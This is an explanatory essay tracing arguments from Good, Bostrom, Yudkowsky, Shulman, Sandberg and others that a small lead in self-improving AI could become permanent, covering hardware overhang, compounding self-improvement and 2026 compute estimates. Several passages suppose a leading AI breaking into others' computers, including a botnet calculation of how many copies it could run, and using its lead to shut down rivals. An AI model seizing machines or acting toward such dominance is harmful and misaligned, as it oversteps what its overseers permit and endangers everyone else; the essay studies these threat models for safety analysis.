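# Hardware overhang and returns on cognitive reinvestment: why a small lead in AI was expected to become permanent

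## The argument and where it came from

Between 2010 and 2013, a handful of writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) argued that the first project to build an AI capable of improving itself might never be caught, even if its nearest rival was only months or days behind. They relied mainly on two ideas. One is the *hardware overhang*, a stock of existing computers far larger than one AI system needs. If the software for AI proves harder to produce than the machines, whoever writes it can immediately run it on a very large scale. The other is *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, the amount of further improvement an AI gets by using its improved abilities to improve itself.

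Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the sharpest version of the claim in a few lines of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He described a leading AI whose abilities rise steeply late in its self-improvement, while its nearest competitor is seven days behind. That week becomes a technological gap so wide that the leader can choose to shut its competitors down, confine them or limit their growth. Yudkowsky presented this as one extreme of a range of scenarios, but he leaned towards that extreme.

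Getting from a week's head start to control over every competitor takes five steps:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. Its improvements run on computers that already exist, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories.
3. The AI reinvests its gains in further research, and the gains compound.
4. The leader's margin over its rivals grows.
5. The leader uses that margin to stop them.

No single author of the period set out all five steps in this order. Different texts supplied different steps, for different readers. If the first three hold, progress speeds up, but every project might speed up together. The fourth adds that the leader pulls away, and only the fifth implies that its lead is permanent. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence that AI progress is accelerating as evidence that somebody will win for good.

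### Terms

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until they far exceed human ability. Yudkowsky distinguished this from a general economic speedup. His example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run software copies of scanned human brains, these copies do skilled work, and the world economy doubles within months. Nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest existing human, and the model does not address whether a smarter mind could design one smarter still.

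A *lead* is how far one AI project is ahead of the next, measured in either time or capability. When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose a rival follows exactly the leader's path, six months later. If capability has been doubling every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it has been doubling every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. In claims that a small lead becomes a huge one, the small lead is usually measured in time and the huge one in capability.

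The word *singleton* comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One route he named was a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) that gave one agency a "decisive lead", which it could use to keep others from catching up. The fifth step of the argument was therefore in print well before the hardware overhang, and in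 Bostrom's note it requires only a sufficiently large technological lead, not an AI that improves itself.

### From Good's machine to the forecasts of cheap hardware

The first and third steps go back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

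That paragraph is now the most famous part of Good's paper, which was mainly about a theory of how the brain works that he hoped would help somebody build the machine. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building it early. In the famous paragraph, he gives no rate for the explosion and mentions no competing projects. Yudkowsky later pointed out that Good had assumed more than he needed, since an AI that is very good at computer science could start the process while remaining poor at, say, charming people into doing what it wants. The first step therefore requires an AI that is good at one kind of work, rather than one that surpasses humans at everything.

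Good was not quite the first to have this idea. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) traced it to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann described a critical level of complexity above which automata can build others more complex than themselves, a process that can become explosive. Below that level, they can only build simpler ones. In 1951, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people soon after they got started, and Good had already used the word "explosion" in 1959.

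Muehlhauser's timeline also contains an early version of the argument's conclusion. In 1966 a writer named Cade predicted that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, that other nations would have to hand control to machines of their own or submit, and that the process would end with one supreme authority over the whole Earth. Cade's machine wins by making better political and economic decisions than human leaders. The passage goes directly from the first machine to world domination, without mentioning self-improvement or spare computers.

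The hardware part of the argument came from separate forecasts about when AI would arrive. Several prominent figures expected it soon because hardware was getting cheaper. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, 2010) attributed this reasoning to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and summarised it as follows: within several decades, processing power beyond that of the human brain will be inexpensive; once it is, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades; so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly attacked the second premise, because people can own a fast computer without knowing how to program human-level AI on it.

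This forecast doesn't cover rivals or what happens after the first AI. But it raises the question of what happens to all the hardware in the meantime if the critics are right and the software comes late, a question the forecasters had little reason to ask.

### The debate of 2008

Whether one project could pull away from the others became a subject in its own right in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson began with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It comes into the open only when its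 costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of managing this.

In the UberTool scenario, a company of human toolmakers takes the place of the AI in the second half of the chain. The company compounds its gains, pulls ahead and takes over. Hanson doubted that this could happen, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be any different.

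He then listed features of a competition that tend to put the best entrant far ahead of the others or keep it close to them, among them how much depends on a few crucial design choices and how much competitors can learn about each other's work. Yudkowsky complained that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and the distinction remained in use. In a *local* takeoff, one project improves so fast that it leaves all the others behind, while in a *global* one, many projects improve together. He also added a feature of his own, recursivity, which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. This connects the third step to the fourth. Gains that compound inside one project will widen the gap only if they compound faster than other projects can copy them or make their own.

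### The texts of 2010 to 2013

Most of the writing that followed came from the Singularity Institute in California (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, appears most often. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a paper for a European conference on computing and philosophy, Shulman (2009) started from the worry that an intelligence explosion might be too fast for people to deliberate about it or supervise it.

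Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) briefly gave the first three steps of the argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short Singularity Institute introduction for outsiders and possible collaborators. They suspected that AI was primarily a software problem, so that when the software came there might be "a glut of hardware" on which to run many fast copies. Each improvement would make the AIs better at research, but returns might diminish as the AIs used up the easiest improvements first. They admitted that the resulting rate of improvement was hard to estimate, but thought it would be high. They worried that superintelligence might arrive before researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. They mentioned an arms race only as something to avoid, since the competitor most willing to cut corners on safety might win it.

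Shulman and Sandberg presented their paper in Munich that October, at a conference in the same philosophy series. It is the main source for the hardware overhang, and its subject is how fast and how predictable an intelligence explosion would be. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) concluded that if an intelligence explosion happens at all, an early one is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one, because more idle hardware would be available to a late one. He discussed first-mover advantage as a consequence. He argued that a sudden breakthrough would leave societies unprepared, with little time to make the AIs docile, and would create strong first-mover advantages and a reason to compromise on safety. He did not work out in the post how large those advantages would be or how long they would last.

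The next two texts were extended abstracts for an academic volume called *Singularity Hypotheses*. Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, gave four reasons to expect a rapid transition once human-level AI exists:

- Software can run faster on faster hardware, which brains cannot.
- Once one AI exists, making another means copying a file, so the population can expand to fill the available computers. The AIs might rent these for as long as an extra copy earns more than its computing costs, or they might break into them.
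- Researchers can edit and test AIs with the speed and precision of ordinary programming.
- Once an AI is better at AI design than the team that built it, each improvement also improves the thing doing the improving.

They cited Shulman and Sandberg on the hardware. Their abstract, like the 2010 introduction, covers the first three steps. It compares AI with humanity as a whole but doesn't compare AI projects with each other.

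Shulman and Armstrong (2011) asked whether states would race to build advanced AI and whether treaties could restrain them. They did not think that AI weapons alone would upset the balance of power, since a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion was different because it would speed up the development of all other technologies. A rival only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind until its own explosion began. A lead of one generation would probably not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, but a lead of many generations might.

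Shulman and Armstrong cited nuclear weapons as evidence that gaps of the necessary length occur. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union was helped by espionage and Britain by formal participation in the American project. The United States did not use its four years alone to make its monopoly permanent. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a state with an intelligence explosion could do so with far fewer resources and far less loss of life. Their argument depended on the speedup being large, and they left the balance between growth inside a project and the spread of technology to others for the full paper to examine. Later work tended to omit this caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled how much safety competing teams give up in order to finish first, assumed that the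 first AI would be very powerful.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report is by far the longest of these texts, at about ninety pages. He wrote it to pose to other researchers the open problem of whether an AI can get sustained returns from reinvesting its improvements, and he borrowed a multiplication factor, *k*, from nuclear physics to frame it. One section of about six pages covers winner-take-all outcomes and sketches two extremes. The sentence about the seven days belongs to the "extremely local" scenario, which assumes that there are few leading projects, that they keep most of their research secret, that their designs differ so much that they could hardly trade improvements anyway, and that the leader has found a basic algorithmic advance nobody else has. In the "extremely global" scenario, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, laggards catch up using easily acquired knowledge, and nobody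 gets far ahead.

Yudkowsky expected an outcome nearer the local extreme, mostly because he thought the returns on reinvestment would be large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about the other conditions. He granted that Hanson had shifted his view somewhat, and he thought the balance might be close enough for policy to change the outcome.

Shulman and Armstrong had written of a "decisive advantage" in 2011, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised *decisive strategic advantage*, the term now used for what the leader would need. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gave his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asked separately whether a project will gain such an advantage and whether it will use the advantage to form a singleton, two questions that the fifth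 step combines. Grace added that all the copies of an AI taken together might be far more capable than the rest of humanity without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies might work for different owners, a possibility the earlier texts had mostly passed over. She thought this was the usual outcome with new technologies.

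## Hardware overhang: when the software arrives after the computers

### The forecast and its weak premise

Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen to the growing stock of computers if the software for AI came late. In his summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gave the forecasters' argument looser dates than the paper had. Moore's law, the trend by which the same money buys about twice as much computing power every year or two, would make brain-level processors cheap by about 2040, and the software would follow within three decades. He also added the premise that the resulting AI would set off an intelligence explosion, which would then come by about 2070.

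Sandberg found the forecast about processors "pretty plausible" and remarked on how optimistic the semiconductor industry's latest roadmap was. He gave moderate odds to the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion, reasoning that a skilled AI can run fast and in many copies, and that people did not evolve to be good at AI research. The critics, among them the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers, had attacked the assumption that cheap hardware would soon lead to the software.

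Shulman and Sandberg spent much of their talk on evidence of how far better hardware had improved AI programs, and found the link weak in many fields. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use bigger datasets. They had also helped indirectly, because the growth of the computer industry drew more clever people into computer science. But better software often produced bigger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but the intelligence of the programs had not grown comparably.

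Other figures from the time support this. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cited a report by the US President's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This shows that software can matter more than hardware, but it is only one well-defined problem, where programmers knew exactly what they were trying to speed up. It doesn't settle whether enough hardware would eventually bring the software for general intelligence. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by the forecasting project AI Impacts, described two extreme possibilities. The brain might rely on easy algorithmic ideas that the first team with a big enough computer would stumble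 on, or on ideas so far from anything people know that no realistic amount of computing could make up for them. AI Impacts expected the truth to lie somewhere in between.

Sandberg leaned towards the critics. He suspected that AI research faced a serial bottleneck, meaning that some steps had to happen one after another, so extra chips and researchers would not bring the crucial ideas much sooner. In early 2011 Salamon and Bostrom reported that most AI researchers also suspected that software was holding the field back.

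### If hardware is the limit, and if software is

Suppose first that the software is easy and the hardware is the obstacle. Someone will then build human-level AI as soon as any project can afford a computer big enough to run it. Sandberg imagined the future counterpart of Sequoia, a large American supercomputer, or of Google's servers. Running one AI would take nearly all of the project's computing power, so even if that AI is a good researcher, the project can add more copies only as fast as new machines arrive.

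Now suppose the software is hard to write. Chip makers don't wait for AI researchers, so computers keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run a human-level AI. When someone works out how to write the software, the hardware is far better than it needs to be, and the program can spread across it at once. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. He said its owner could run many copies of the program, run one copy faster, or run a bigger version, and he thought the overhang made a rapid and sharp intelligence explosion possible.

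AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) adds the condition that it must be possible to divert the machines to AI, though they need not be idle. If they can be diverted, the world goes from no powerful AI systems to a large number almost at once. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is very expensive and such systems stay rare for a while.

Chess gives a small example in hindsight. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modern chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. So a machine that could have matched Deep Blue was on sale three years before the match, but people lacked the program. The post estimates that modern algorithms gave a gain of about a factor of 100 in computing power,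 or ten years of hardware progress. It also found that chess programs based on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, adapt less well to slow machines, so the size of an overhang depends on the kind of program that arrives.

Sandberg argued that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early explosion that at first grows no faster than Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth, even though people who doubt that AI is coming soon often assume that slow progress means it will also come gently.

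There seem to be two ways to argue that the transition would be gradual even if the software arrives late. Chip progress might stall soon after it becomes affordable to run a single copy, in which case little surplus hardware would build up even if the software were decades late. Or the software might arrive piecemeal. If half-capable programs are already worth running, their owners will fill the machines with them, and each better program will replace a slightly worse one. A sharp transition needs a long period of disappointing results followed by a sudden success. Sandberg pictured it this way, with the right insights and experiments finally cohering after endless failures.

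### What Sandberg wanted done about it

Sandberg suggested preparing for a late breakthrough by building institutions: researchers who recognise the risk, incentives that limit the spread of the technology and hold back arms races, and possibly a deliberate slowing of Moore's law. But he recognised that most people, almost by definition, would not see the breakthrough coming, and that few would pay to maintain elaborate protections against something that looked unlikely. He also doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

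Shulman and Armstrong used Chalmers's term "motivational defeaters" for decisions to restrict or slow AI even when people know how to build it. They gave a reason to think that states, at least, would not make such decisions. A state that expects an overwhelming military advantage from being ahead has a strong incentive not to hold back.

The alternative was to make the transition happen earlier. One way is to work on the software problem now, which Sandberg presumed was very hard because otherwise somebody would have solved it already. The other is to scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it, which is known as brain emulation or uploading. Funding for better scanning machines and more neuroscience could bring emulation closer, and Sandberg expected such a transition to depend mainly on hardware. But if scanning advances while neuroscience stalls, computing power will accumulate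 until the missing biology is understood, creating a hardware overhang for emulation too.

The same reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because delaying the software without slowing chip production makes the surplus larger. The transition then starts later but happens faster. Slowing chip production as well would avoid this, but Sandberg could not imagine anyone choosing to do that.

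### A thousand copies on the first day

The surplus of computing power can build up quickly. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and that in some year a project's whole budget would buy just enough to run one human-level AI, but the software doesn't exist yet. If the software arrives 15 years later, computing power per dollar will have doubled ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. The same budget could then run about 1,000 copies from the first day.

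If the software had arrived at the start of those 15 years, the project would have had one copy on the first day, two after 18 months and four after three years, unless it found more money or its AI found savings. Reaching 1,000 would have taken the full 15 years. With the overhang, all that growth happens in a single day, so people can't get used to four or forty copies before they have to deal with a thousand.

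The owner could also use all the hardware to run one mind faster. At 1,024 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

A thousand human-level researchers are only as many as one large laboratory employs. For the overhang to be overwhelming, it has to be much larger than in this example or spread over many more machines than one project owns, or the copies have to improve themselves. The number of copies also depends heavily on how late the software arrives. A delay of six years gives 16 copies, and a delay of 30 years gives about a million.

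If a rival with the same budget writes equivalent software six months after the leader, it also starts with about 1,000 copies, since the computers to run them are still available. If it buys its machines new, it gets about a quarter more computing power than the leader got for the same money, because hardware has improved for another six months.

By then the leader's copies have done about 500 researcher-years of work. If both sides keep working at the same rate, the rival never closes that gap, but the gap shrinks as a proportion of the total. After one more year the leader has accumulated 1,500 researcher-years to the rival's 1,000. Ten years after the rival's start, the totals are 10,500 and 10,000, a difference of five per cent. An overhang makes progress start abruptly for everybody, so both projects have had its benefit in the race that follows.

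The leader could do better than this in two ways. First, if its copies improve themselves, and the improved copies make further improvements faster, those first 500 researcher-years can be worth much more than any later 500. Yudkowsky treated this question of returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. Second, the leader could take the machines its rival would have used. Two projects can use the same idea but not the same processor at the same moment, so a leader that buys, rents or breaks into enough of the world's computers during its six months alone leaves fewer for whoever comes next. Depending on how many machines are within reach, an unclaimed overhang could then become a lasting difference in size between the projects.

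### Does a thousand times the hardware mean a thousand times the ability?

The arithmetic so far has assumed that hardware translates directly into research. Sandberg assumed much the same when he wrote that an AI's effective intelligence would be proportional to the fast hardware it could use. *Why AI may not foom*, a sceptical post about self-improving AI, also treats intelligence as roughly the product of software quality and hardware. On that formula, a thousandfold overhang means a thousandfold more intelligence. The assumption is convenient for a model, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

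Speed is the plainest case. By the time of these papers, computers were gaining power mainly by adding processors that work side by side, and much less by making each processor faster. Sotala brought in Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to show what this does. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can be split among *n* processors and the remainder cannot, the program runs faster by a factor of

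1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95 per cent of a mind's work can be divided among processors, 1,000 processors would run it about 20 times as fast as one. Even a million would not make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining five per cent would still take just as long. So an overhang of 1,000 might produce a speedup of only 20 and leave most of the hardware idle during that task.

Sotala thought the surplus hardware would still be useful. Engineers usually use extra processors to work on bigger problems, and a mind might likewise consider more things at once or follow more trains of thought. Since the brain is massively parallel, at least some of the algorithms behind intelligence must suit parallel hardware. He also noted that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This suggests that greater size helps somewhat, but it is weak evidence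 about a mind a thousand times bigger, because no brains in those studies differ that much in size while sharing the same design.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. He considered what would happen if a society of simulated minds lived in a simulated world and the whole simulation ran faster. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their surroundings would speed up along with them. To people outside, the minds would seem to speed up, but their abilities would be unchanged.

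An AI running 1,000 times as fast does in a day what would otherwise take it almost three years. That is an enormous advantage over a competitor who needs the full three years, but only on problems the AI could solve given enough time. The overhang by itself only lets the owner run the same AI faster or in more copies, and the owner still has to hope that the AI can use the extra time or copies to develop a better one.

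Running more copies raises a similar difficulty, which follows from the overhang argument itself. Sandberg thought software would be late because 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. The same is presumably true of copies. The more firmly someone believes that adding researchers does little for AI research, the larger the overhang they should expect, and the less they should expect many copies to accomplish with it. Faster minds partly avoid this problem because they finish the successive steps sooner, at least when those steps consist of thinking.

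### What digital minds can do that people cannot

The case for taking the copies seriously also rests on the advantages of their hardware. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), compared this hardware with the brain. The skull and a limited supply of energy restrict the brain's size, while a machine could fill a warehouse. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, far slower than signals in electronics. Neurons also fire so slowly that the brain cannot quickly carry out any computation that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence.

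Sotala made the fullest list of the advantages digital minds would have. A mind ten per cent faster than an equally skilled competitor gains more than an extra month every year. Another copy of a trained AI costs only the hardware it occupies, whereas a human child needs two or three decades before it can do skilled work, and raising one to adulthood in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 in the estimates he used. If an upload gets tired, its owner can delete it and start again from a version saved when it was fresh. A mind that masters a skill may be able to pass it to others as a file.

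Copies might also cooperate better than people do. Large groups of humans struggle to achieve even shared goals, because each member gains by leaving the work to somebody else. Copies that have the same goals and do not care about their own survival would not have this problem. Sotala was less sure about uploads, who may work together no better than the humans they came from, and thought that having many copies of them could even be a drawback.

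An AI could also improve itself by experiment. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change something different in each, test them all over an extended period and keep the ones that improved. An overhang is directly useful for this because every variant needs a computer to run on.

Sotala stated the assumptions behind his inventory. The hardware advantages depend on continued progress in hardware, and copying requires enough hardware to run many minds. Nearly all the other advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be difficult and slow however many copies work on the problem. Organisations gain only from adding people, cannot speed their members up, and grow less efficient as they get bigger. These limits count against a view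 he also mentioned, that companies, universities and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would make them stronger without changing anything fundamental.

All of these are advantages over humans. A rival AI project also has a digital mind that it can copy, edit and speed up. These advantages therefore help explain why human institutions might fail to keep up with the first AI projects, but not why the second project would fail to keep up with the first.

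### Getting at the machines

The number of copies a leader could run depends on which computers it can reach and how much computing one mind needs. Sotala worked out one case, in which an AI breaks into other people's machines. The largest estimate he had found for a botnet (a network of computers that an attacker secretly controls) was 350,000 machines. He assumed that the AI could do no better than the best human hackers, that personal computers had become 100 times as powerful as in 2012, and that one mind needed 10 trillion operations a second. Under those assumptions, the AI could run about 12,000 copies of itself.

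The result depends mostly on the last assumption, the computing power an AI needs. Nobody knew that figure, and it can determine whether any overhang exists. Estimates in Sotala's survey for a purpose-built AI include 100 billion and 100 trillion operations a second. The same botnet could run 1.2 million copies at the lower figure and about 1,200 at the higher one. For a brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom had put the requirement at a billion billion operations a second or more, in which case the whole botnet could not run a single copy in real time.

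AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in 2020) gave a 30 per cent chance that hardware as powerful as a brain, and no more expensive to run than one, already existed. It gave a 45 per cent chance that such hardware would appear by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance that it would appear later, though AI Impacts was not confident in any of these figures. On these estimates, there was a fair chance that the surplus had been building up for years.

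Raw operations per second also overstate what old machines can do. As *Measuring hardware overhang* points out, an algorithm may need special processing units or more memory than existing computers have. No program will drive a car on an Atari, for example. If the first powerful AI needs a new kind of component, most of the world's computers won't be able to run it, and the leader will have to wait for factories to make enough of those components.

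### The overhang in 2026

Developers of frontier AI in 2026 look at first like Sandberg's hardware-limited projects. Nobody has a warehouse of chips sitting idle for lack of the right program. The developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year, and its main competitor OpenAI's has been rising threefold. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Companies train their best models near the limit of what they can afford, and a single training run can take three months or more.

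Sandberg's summary considers only the hardware needed to run an AI, so on his account the first human-level AI to come out of such a project should be the only copy its computer can run. But today's systems must first be trained on enormous quantities of text and practice, which takes vastly more computing than running one copy of the result. A company with enough machines to train a frontier model and serve it to customers can run a very large number of copies as soon as the model is ready. A project can therefore be short of hardware until the breakthrough and have an overhang immediately afterwards, a case that Sandberg's two branches leave out.

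How large is it? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that the computers of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at AI research. Leading companies employ thousands. The calculation uses tokens, the fragments of words in which these models read and write:

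- OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day.
- In a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers.

They allowed for a factor of ten either way in the tokens per working day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

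The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a calculation from the previous year. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, about 44 per cent of its total stock, and that these could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI converted tokens into human working days in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's capacity equivalent to 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens that models needed for software tasks. This was far higher for the same amount of human work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent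 interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The older way to make such estimates is to divide a stock of computing power by the power of a human brain. Epoch AI tried that as well, assuming the brain performs a million billion operations a second, and got only about 100,000 workers. The two methods differ by a factor of 70, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But even the smallest is about ten times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted as working at frontier AI companies in any role.

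The estimate by Chan and colleagues depends most on their stated assumption that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing to run as today's systems. It might well need more, since developers often get better answers by letting a model think for longer. If it needed 100 times as much computing for a day's work, 20 million researchers would become 200,000, which is still dozens of times the research staff of any AI company. The bottom of the range would fall to 20,000, which is a large research organisation but no longer on a different scale from existing ones.

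The machines are also already in use answering questions for customers, who pay for the chips. On the central estimate, a developer that moved a tenth of its capacity to research would have 2 million researchers, but it would have to decide whether they were worth the lost revenue. They would work in parallel, so the doubts about crowds apply fully to them. The calculation also leaves out the computers they would need for their experiments.

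The overhang also keeps growing after a model appears. Since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Cheaper chips account for some of the fall, but to the extent that it comes from more efficient software, the same machines can run more copies of an equally able system. Moore's law took 15 years to turn one affordable copy into a thousand in the worked example, while a 13-fold annual fall takes less than three. A good part of the modern surplus therefore builds up after the software arrives, through the same kind of research that produced it, rather than beforehand as Sandberg's had to.

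For the same reason, the sudden jump from no AI to a thousand copies is unlikely to happen quite as Sandberg imagined. The machines are already full of AI systems that can do only some of a researcher's work. As Epoch AI stressed, its millions of digital workers can stand in for people only on tasks that current models can do, a share that grows with each new model. An expert-level system would take over machines from a slightly weaker one. The change could still be abrupt if the lack of a few last skills had held back all the rest of the work.

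OpenAI and Anthropic each spend, or are close to spending, tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so whichever is second to build an AI that does expert-level AI research will also have the hardware to run millions of copies of it. If the second company is six months behind and each can run 20 million copies, the leader will have a head start of 10 million researcher-years. No AI project has ever had nearly that much work to draw on. How much it would help depends on how much improvement is left to find and how much each discovery speeds up the next.

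## Returns on cognitive reinvestment: when self-improvement continues and when it dies out

### The Chicago reactor

Suppose an AI makes itself 10 per cent better at AI research. If the improved AI finds another 10 per cent, and each later version does the same, the gains compound. If it finds only 1 per cent, and the next version a tenth of 1 per cent, the process soon dies out. Before turning to minds, Yudkowsky looked at a simpler process with this structure, the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942.

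The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, and the split atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The number *k* is how many new neutrons one neutron leads to on average, allowing for those that escape the pile without splitting anything. Adding bricks raises *k*, because a neutron then passes more uranium on its way out. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His team held *k* down with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then slowly drew one rod out.

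After each of the early pulls, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, as it does when *k* is below 1. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously. If *k* is 0.9, each of these leads to 0.9 of a neutron, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the chain adds up to 10, counting the first neutron. The total is 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.99 gives 100. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. After the last pull, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when fourteen doublings had multiplied the level about 16,000 times.

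Doubling took two minutes, which is slow for a nuclear reaction, because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. They come from fragments of split atoms that decay afterwards. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* was only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of multiplying by 1.0006 in both cases, but a round lasts about a tenth of a second on average with the delayed neutrons and less than a ten-thousandth of a second without them.

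In the AI version, *k* is how much further improvement one unit of self-improvement produces. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He noted that an AI may look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out. He also noted that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would stop levelling off, but nobody understood minds well enough to make the same prediction about an AI.

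### Three cases

Yudkowsky called the case of *k* well below 1 the "intelligence fizzle". People who expect it reason that most hard problems involve searching through an enormous number of possibilities, so each further step in performance takes many times more work than the last. An AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself then gets back only the logarithm of *w*, and reinvesting that return achieves practically nothing. With logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work return 3 units. If the AI adds those 3 to the original 1,000, the return rises to 3.0013. Adding 3.0013 instead of 3 makes no difference to the result until the seventh digit.

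This calculation treats the gain as a one-time increase, which slightly understates the effect of self-improvement. Suppose instead that the AI keeps working, that its ability is the base-10 logarithm of all the work it has done so far, and that it does that many units of work per day. Starting from 1,000 units, it takes about 2,460 days to raise its ability from 3 to 4, and another 19,300 to get from 4 to 5. At a constant 3 units per day, those steps would take 3,000 and 30,000 days. Self-improvement shortens both steps, but each step still takes much longer than the one before, and here the second takes nearly eight times as long as the first.

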